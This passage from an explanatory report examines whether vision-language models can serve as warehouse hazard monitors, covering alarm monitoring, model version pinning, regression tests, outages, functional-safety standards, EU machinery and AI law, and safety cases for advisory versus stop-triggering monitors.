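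Alarm counts can reveal a problem between tests, but the site has to look for falls as well as rises. A fall may mean that the aisle has become safer or that the camera's lens is dirty. Suppose each of the 20 cameras averages five alarms a day. If the alarms were independent, a working camera would have a day with no alarms only 0.7% of the time, which across 20 cameras is about once a week. One silent day is therefore a reason to check the camera's image, and to stop relying on that camera if the next day is silent too.

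### When the provider changes the model

A hosted model can change even if no one at the warehouse changes anything. If the software requests a model by a general name, the provider may direct that name to a newer version. Requesting one exact version, called version pinning, lets the site decide when to switch. The site should also keep the prompt, image size, frame rate and alarm rule the same as in the test.

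A site can pin a model version only as long as the provider keeps it available. A site that downloads an open model can keep it indefinitely, but then has to maintain the computers and fix security problems itself. A contract with a provider should specify how much notice the site will get before a version is withdrawn, and the notice should be long enough to test the replacement.

A newer model may catch more hazards and still be worse for the warehouse. In the robot tests by Cui and colleagues described earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 missed fewer hazards than GPT-6 Astra but more often responded when it didn't need to. A similar change after an update could put the warehouse far over its limit on needless slowdowns.

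A regression set is a fixed collection of clips that the site runs again whenever something changes. The warehouse could use its 277 staged hazards, their safe twins and some ordinary footage. Suppose the old version catches 260 of the hazards and the new one catches 246. Recall falls from 94% to 89%, and the two versions give different answers on 30 clips:

| | New version catches it | New version misses it |
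|---|---|---|
| Old version catches it | 238 | 22 |
| Old version misses it | 8 | 9 |

The 30 differences alone are weak evidence that the new version is worse, because GPT-5.5 changed its answer on about one clip in ten when Wang and colleagues repeated the same test, which would be about 28 of 277. The 22 to 8 split is stronger evidence. If the versions were equally good and the events independent, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. The warehouse should therefore keep the old version and find out which hazards the new one misses.

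The new version should also run in shadow mode alongside the old one before it takes over. When the monitor misses a real hazard, the site should add the clip to the regression set. But once the vendor has tuned the model or prompt on those clips, the site needs new events to estimate recall.

### Self-tests and outages

A self-test uses a planted hazard to check that the monitor still works. Playing a recorded clip into the software each morning tests the connection, the model and the route to the alarm, but not the camera. To test the camera, someone has to stage a hazard in front of it, for example by walking past without a safety vest. Testing four cameras a day would cover all 20 in the warehouse every five working days. The software should intercept the test alarms so that the daily tests don't slow any forklifts, and staff should occasionally test the slowdown in a closed aisle.

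The planted hazard should be one that the monitor always catches when it is working properly. If the site used hazards that the monitor normally catches 90% of the time, a daily test on 20 cameras would produce an average of two failures a day even with nothing wrong. Missing an easy hazard is a meaningful sign of a fault, but passing is weak evidence that the monitor can catch harder ones.

Some faults produce no error message. If a camera freezes on an image of an empty aisle, the model will keep answering "safe". The software should check that each frame has a new timestamp and that the image itself changes, since even images of an empty aisle vary slightly from frame to frame. It should also discard verdicts that arrive too late and treat a missing verdict as a fault.

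Outages reduce the share of hazards that a monitor catches. A monitor with a recall of 90% that works 95% of the time catches 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% of hazards, if outages are unrelated to danger. In the warehouse, about 36 hazard events a year would occur while the monitor was down. A power cut could be more dangerous than an average outage, because it might disable the cameras and the lights together.

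Each task needs its own fallback for when the monitor is down. Forklifts should stay slow in shared aisles until the monitor is producing current verdicts again. The supervisor can walk the aisles every hour to look for leaning pallets. Checks for missing vests can wait until the monitor is working again. The outage alert should reach whoever has to start these measures by a route that doesn't depend on the failed network.

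In the opinion article *The Hidden Safety Risk of AI* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026), Shawn Galloway warns that relying on machines to watch for danger could weaken people's ability to recover when something goes wrong. The mine trial can't test this because the inspectors kept working throughout. A warehouse that continues some inspections without the monitor's help would keep those skills in use and regularly gather evidence of what the monitor misses. It can also slow the forklifts and switch the monitor off for one planned shift every few months to check whether the supervisor still finds the leaning pallet.

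## What safety standards and law require

The warehouse's plan leaves the protective stop to the forklifts' laser scanners. The main reason comes from functional safety, the branch of engineering for protective functions carried out by control systems. If people rely on a function to prevent injury, its designers have to show that it reaches a stated level of integrity, and a good test score is only part of the evidence they need.

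### Integrity levels

ISO 13849, the main international standard for safety-related controls on machinery, has five performance levels. Designers choose the required level from the severity of the possible injury, how often people are exposed, and whether they could avoid the harm. Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that could leave the function unable to protect anyone:

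| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures at the weaker edge |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 hours (about 1 year) |
| b | 0.000003 to 0.00001 | 100,000 hours (11 years) |
| c | 0.000001 to 0.000003 | 333,000 hours (38 years) |
| d | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | 1 million hours (114 years) |
| e | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 | 10 million hours (1,140 years) |

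ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, requires performance level d for detecting people in a truck's path. A system's level depends on its failure rate, whether it has a second channel that can take over, and how many of its own faults it detects.

IEC 61508, the general standard on which many industry standards build, separates random hardware failures from systematic ones. A relay wearing out is a random failure, and engineers can estimate how often this happens from records of similar relays. A design mistake is systematic because it causes the same failure whenever the same conditions occur. All software failures are systematic. For these, IEC 61508 requires methods of specification, design, review and testing that become stricter as the required integrity rises, rather than a failure rate.

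A VLM's misses are mostly systematic. Even though the computer and program run as intended, the model fails to recognise a worker half hidden by a rack, and will probably fail again in a similar scene. A second relay protects against the first one wearing out, but a second copy of the same VLM would miss many of the same workers. The methods in IEC 61508 also require a reviewer to trace each requirement to the part of the program that fulfils it, which nobody can do for a network with billions of learned parameters. The 2010 edition mentions AI only as a technique for correcting faults, and advises against using it at all but the lowest of the standard's four integrity levels.

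### Missed hazards and dangerous failures

The warehouse has two hazard events a day, so a monitor with a 10% miss rate would miss one every 120 hours on average. At the least strict end of level d, a safety function has one dangerous failure in a million hours, so the monitor would fail about 8,300 times as often.

The two figures measure different things. A dangerous failure is an equipment fault that causes no harm until a hazard occurs, but a broken scanner could miss every hazard for a week if nobody repaired it. A VLM's miss can occur only during a hazard, and the model may catch the next one. The warehouse's two daily hazards also include missing vests and leaning pallets, and other safeguards would prevent many of the remaining injuries.

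Even allowing for these differences, the monitor falls short of level d. If only one missed hazard in 100 would have injured someone, its rate of dangerous failures would still be about 83 times too high. Without that allowance, a monitor facing two hazards a day could miss no more than 12 in a million to reach level d. By the rule of three, a site would need to record 250,000 hazards without a miss to support that claim, which would take the warehouse about 340 years.

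IEC 61508's hourly limits apply to the warehouse monitor because it is needed about 730 times a year. For functions needed no more than once a year, the standard instead limits the chance of failure each time the function is needed, and its lowest level requires that chance to be below one in ten. A vendor could make the warehouse monitor look much better by quoting failures per demand against this limit, which a monitor with a 9% miss rate would appear to meet.

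### What each standard adds

| Standard | Edition | Covers | Use for a VLM monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | 2025 | Industrial robots and the cells they work in | Sets the performance required of a robot's safety functions |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Road vehicles | Deals with hazards that arise without any fault |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | AI in road vehicles | Adds requirements for data, training and monitoring in use |
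| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | Autonomous products, mainly vehicles | Explains what a safety case must address |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | 2024 | AI and functional safety in any industry | Describes methods and risks, without requirements |

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 applied performance level d to most robot safety functions. The 2025 edition specifies the performance of individual functions in more detail, and includes the rules for robots that share a space with people, which used to be in a separate document. A VLM that slows a robot has to meet these levels if it replaces the robot's certified monitoring of the distance to people, but not if the slowdown is an extra precaution.

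ISO 21448 fits a VLM's missed hazards better than the standards on equipment failure do. It covers "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns harm from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation. The standard calls a circumstance that can lead to such harm a triggering condition, for example low sun that hides a worker from the camera. Developers have to list the triggering conditions they know, test how the system behaves in them, and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk meets a limit set in advance. The standard applies only to road vehicles, but a warehouse can borrow the method.

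ISO/PAS 8800 extends this approach to the AI component. Developers must derive safety requirements for the component, show that the training and test data suit those requirements, and keep checking its performance after release. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

UL 4600 centers on the safety case, a written argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. The standard lists many topics that the argument must cover but sets no minimum performance level. A company could therefore address every topic and still have a weak case if its evidence is poor.

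ISO/IEC TR 5469 also covers the use of AI to help engineers design safety functions. It sorts AI technologies into three classes. Engineers can assess the first with existing functional-safety standards and the second with additional methods, but no adequate methods are known for the third. A large VLM that performs the safety function is hard to place in either of the first two classes. The document is a technical report, so assessors cannot certify a system against it.

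Its successor, the TS 22440 series (ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*), should change that. Part 1 will contain requirements, Part 2 will give guidance, and Part 3 contains worked examples. Comments on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. Committee drafts often change considerably before publication, so a site shouldn't buy a monitor on the promise that it will comply with the series.

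### Machinery and AI law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It defines a safety function as one that carries out a protective measure and could increase a risk if it fails. Under the regulation, software sold separately can be a safety component.

The regulation has a category for safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". According to the European Parliament's summary, an independent body must assess every product in this category. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", and most VLMs stop learning before deployment. The certification company Intertek (2025) argues that the term probably covers these models too, because their behaviour still comes from learning.

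The wording partly supports both readings. The regulation requires manufacturers to consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour during its life, which suggests a system that changes after sale. But one stated reason for putting products in the strictest group is uncertainty about how to assess new technologies, which applies equally to a frozen VLM. The choice of reading may matter less than it seems, because devices that detect people are also on a second list. Manufacturers of products on that list can avoid an independent assessment only by following harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. No such standard for VLMs appears to exist, so a vendor should plan for an independent assessment under either reading.

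Industry associations complained about this uncertainty in *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025). They asked for the assessment rule to start at least 24 months after official guidance settles the meaning. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed any delay. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* lists no amendment up to July 2026 that grants a delay.

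Several of the European Union's technical requirements would be hard for a VLM to meet:

- Errors in the logic of a control system must not lead to hazardous situations.
- If part of a protective device fails or is missing, the moving parts must stop or be unable to start.
- Losing the network connection must not create a hazard, which matters for a model that runs in the cloud.
- Systems with self-evolving behaviour must be able to record data on their safety decisions, and the data must be kept for a year.

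A site that builds its own safety component counts as the manufacturer and takes on the manufacturer's duties. Connecting a monitor to a forklift's speed control could also give the site those duties if the change creates a new hazard that requires extra guards or protective devices.

#### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A safety component is high-risk if it belongs to a product that is covered by certain EU safety laws and needs an independent assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties and changed how they apply to machinery. The AI Act still determines which machinery components are high-risk, but the Machinery Regulation will contain the requirements for them. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes this change as a late proposal that long remained contentious.

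| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation, including independent assessment of machine-learning safety components |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for listed high-risk uses, including some monitoring of workers |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for safety components in products such as lifts and medical devices; latest date for the new AI requirements for machinery |

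An assessor may therefore have to judge a machine-learning safety component up to 18 months before the detailed AI requirements apply. In the meantime, manufacturers can use recognised standards written for the AI Act, once these exist.

Under the same amendment, a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) predates the amendment but is built on the same idea. Its examples of safety functions include detecting situations that may lead to physical harm and triggering a safe stop. The guidelines also count missed detections, false alarms and late outputs as possible malfunctions.

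A monitor can therefore be advisory in engineering terms and still be a safety component in law. The warehouse would be safe enough without the VLM's slowdown requests, but their purpose is to protect people from forklifts. A vendor that sells the monitor for this purpose can't avoid the rules by calling it "assistance". A ceiling camera that only reports leaning pallets is probably outside the machinery rules, because it isn't part of a machine. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, so a log of missing vests that identifies individuals could be high-risk even though it doesn't control any forklifts. The warehouse should get legal advice on both before it buys.

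US and Chinese requirements raise similar engineering questions. Under OSHA's rule for mechanical presses, a failure inside a light curtain must not prevent the press from stopping, and must block the next stroke until someone corrects the fault. A VLM that wrongly output "safe" would neither stop the press nor block the next stroke. China's national standard GB/T 16855.1 adopts the performance levels of ISO 13849. Neither country appears to have a rule specifically for VLM monitors on machinery.

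### A safety case for an advisory monitor

The main claim for the warehouse's monitor is that the site stays acceptably safe even when the VLM misses a hazard. The supporting claims could be:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The site is safe enough without the monitor | Risk assessment, and certificates for the forklifts' scanners |
| The monitor can't weaken another safeguard | Wiring and software that let it request a slowdown but never cancel a stop or raise a speed limit |
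| Its alarms create no serious new hazard | Trial of automatic slowdowns in one aisle |
| It catches enough hazards to be worth having | Staged tests and shadow running |
| People keep doing their own checks | Inspection records, and planned shifts with the monitor off |

The argument rests mainly on the first two claims, neither of which depends on how well the VLM works. An engineer can test the second by replacing the model with a program that gives the worst possible answers, such as reporting "safe" whenever a worker is ahead or requesting a slowdown every second. If the scanners still stop the forklifts and nobody is put in danger, the claim holds whichever model the site installs later.

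The fourth claim needs only modest evidence. A test that rules out a miss rate of 5% or more would be far too weak to justify relying on a monitor for a protective stop, but it is a good reason to use one for extra warnings.

### A safety case for a monitor that triggers stops

If the warehouse wants to remove the scanners and rely on the VLM to stop forklifts, the main claim becomes that the VLM stops a forklift before it hits a worker, with level d integrity.

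| Claim | Evidence a site could collect | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Misses are rare enough | 299 events without a miss, which rules out a 1% miss rate | A limit more than 800 times lower |
| Developers controlled systematic faults | Records of the prompt, alarm rule and tests | A way to trace each requirement through the model, and usually the provider's training records |
| The stop always comes in time | Response times with all cameras running | A guaranteed maximum, especially for a cloud model |
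| Every fault leads to a stop | Tests with frozen images and lost connections | A way to detect a confident but wrong "safe" |
| The function stays as tested | A pinned version and a regression set | Control over when the provider withdraws the version |

Ordinary engineering could fill some of these gaps. The site could solve the problem of withdrawn versions by running an open model on its own computers. It could also guarantee a maximum delay by stopping the forklift whenever a verdict missed its deadline, though this would cause more needless stops.

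The first two gaps are much harder to close. A simulator could generate 250,000 hazards, but the result would count only if the site showed that the VLM misses simulated and real workers equally often. The evidence so far gives little reason to assume this. A second sensor could catch some of the VLM's wrong "safe" answers, but if it detects people reliably enough to support level d, it could trigger the stop without the VLM.

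A VLM might have a better chance of meeting the less demanding level a, which is meant for hazards that cause only minor injury and would allow a miss rate of 0.12% at two hazards a day. A site could support that figure with 2,500 staged events and no misses, which would take 125 working days at 20 events a day. The site would still have to address systematic faults, and none of the VLMs described here has come close to catching 99.88% of hazards on a realistic test.

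If the VLM triggers stops while the scanners remain in place, the site can use the first safety case but has to pay more attention to the third claim, because a sudden stop can throw off a load or surprise someone walking behind the forklift.

### Can an extra monitor only help?

Supporters of advisory monitors argue that adding a VLM to a site that already meets its safety standards can only help. The existing scanners work as before, so the VLM may catch additional hazards, and the site is no worse off if it misses one. This reasoning is correct if the VLM can't override the other safeguards and its alarms do no harm.

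It also assumes that people behave as they did before. A supervisor who trusts the monitor may become complacent and stop looking for leaning pallets. Managers may raise the forklifts' speed limit or put off repairing a barrier because they are relying on the monitor.

Suppose the supervisor's walks find 80% of leaning pallets before they fall, and the VLM finds 75%. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.25 = 5%, compared with 20% for the walks alone. If the supervisor then stops walking the aisles, the site misses 25%, which is worse than before it bought the monitor. If the supervisor keeps walking but finds only 20% of the pallets, the combined miss rate is 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%, the same as before.

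The monitor in this example still helps if the supervisor becomes somewhat careless, so the risk of complacency is a weak reason to reject it. That risk does give the site a strong reason to protect its other safeguards. The Machinery Regulation requires emergency stops to back up other safeguards, not replace them, and a site can apply the same rule to its VLM. The safety case should list the walks, barriers and speed limits as conditions of using the monitor. Relaxing any of them because of the VLM would give the VLM a safety function, so anyone who proposes this should have to produce the evidence missing from the second safety case.
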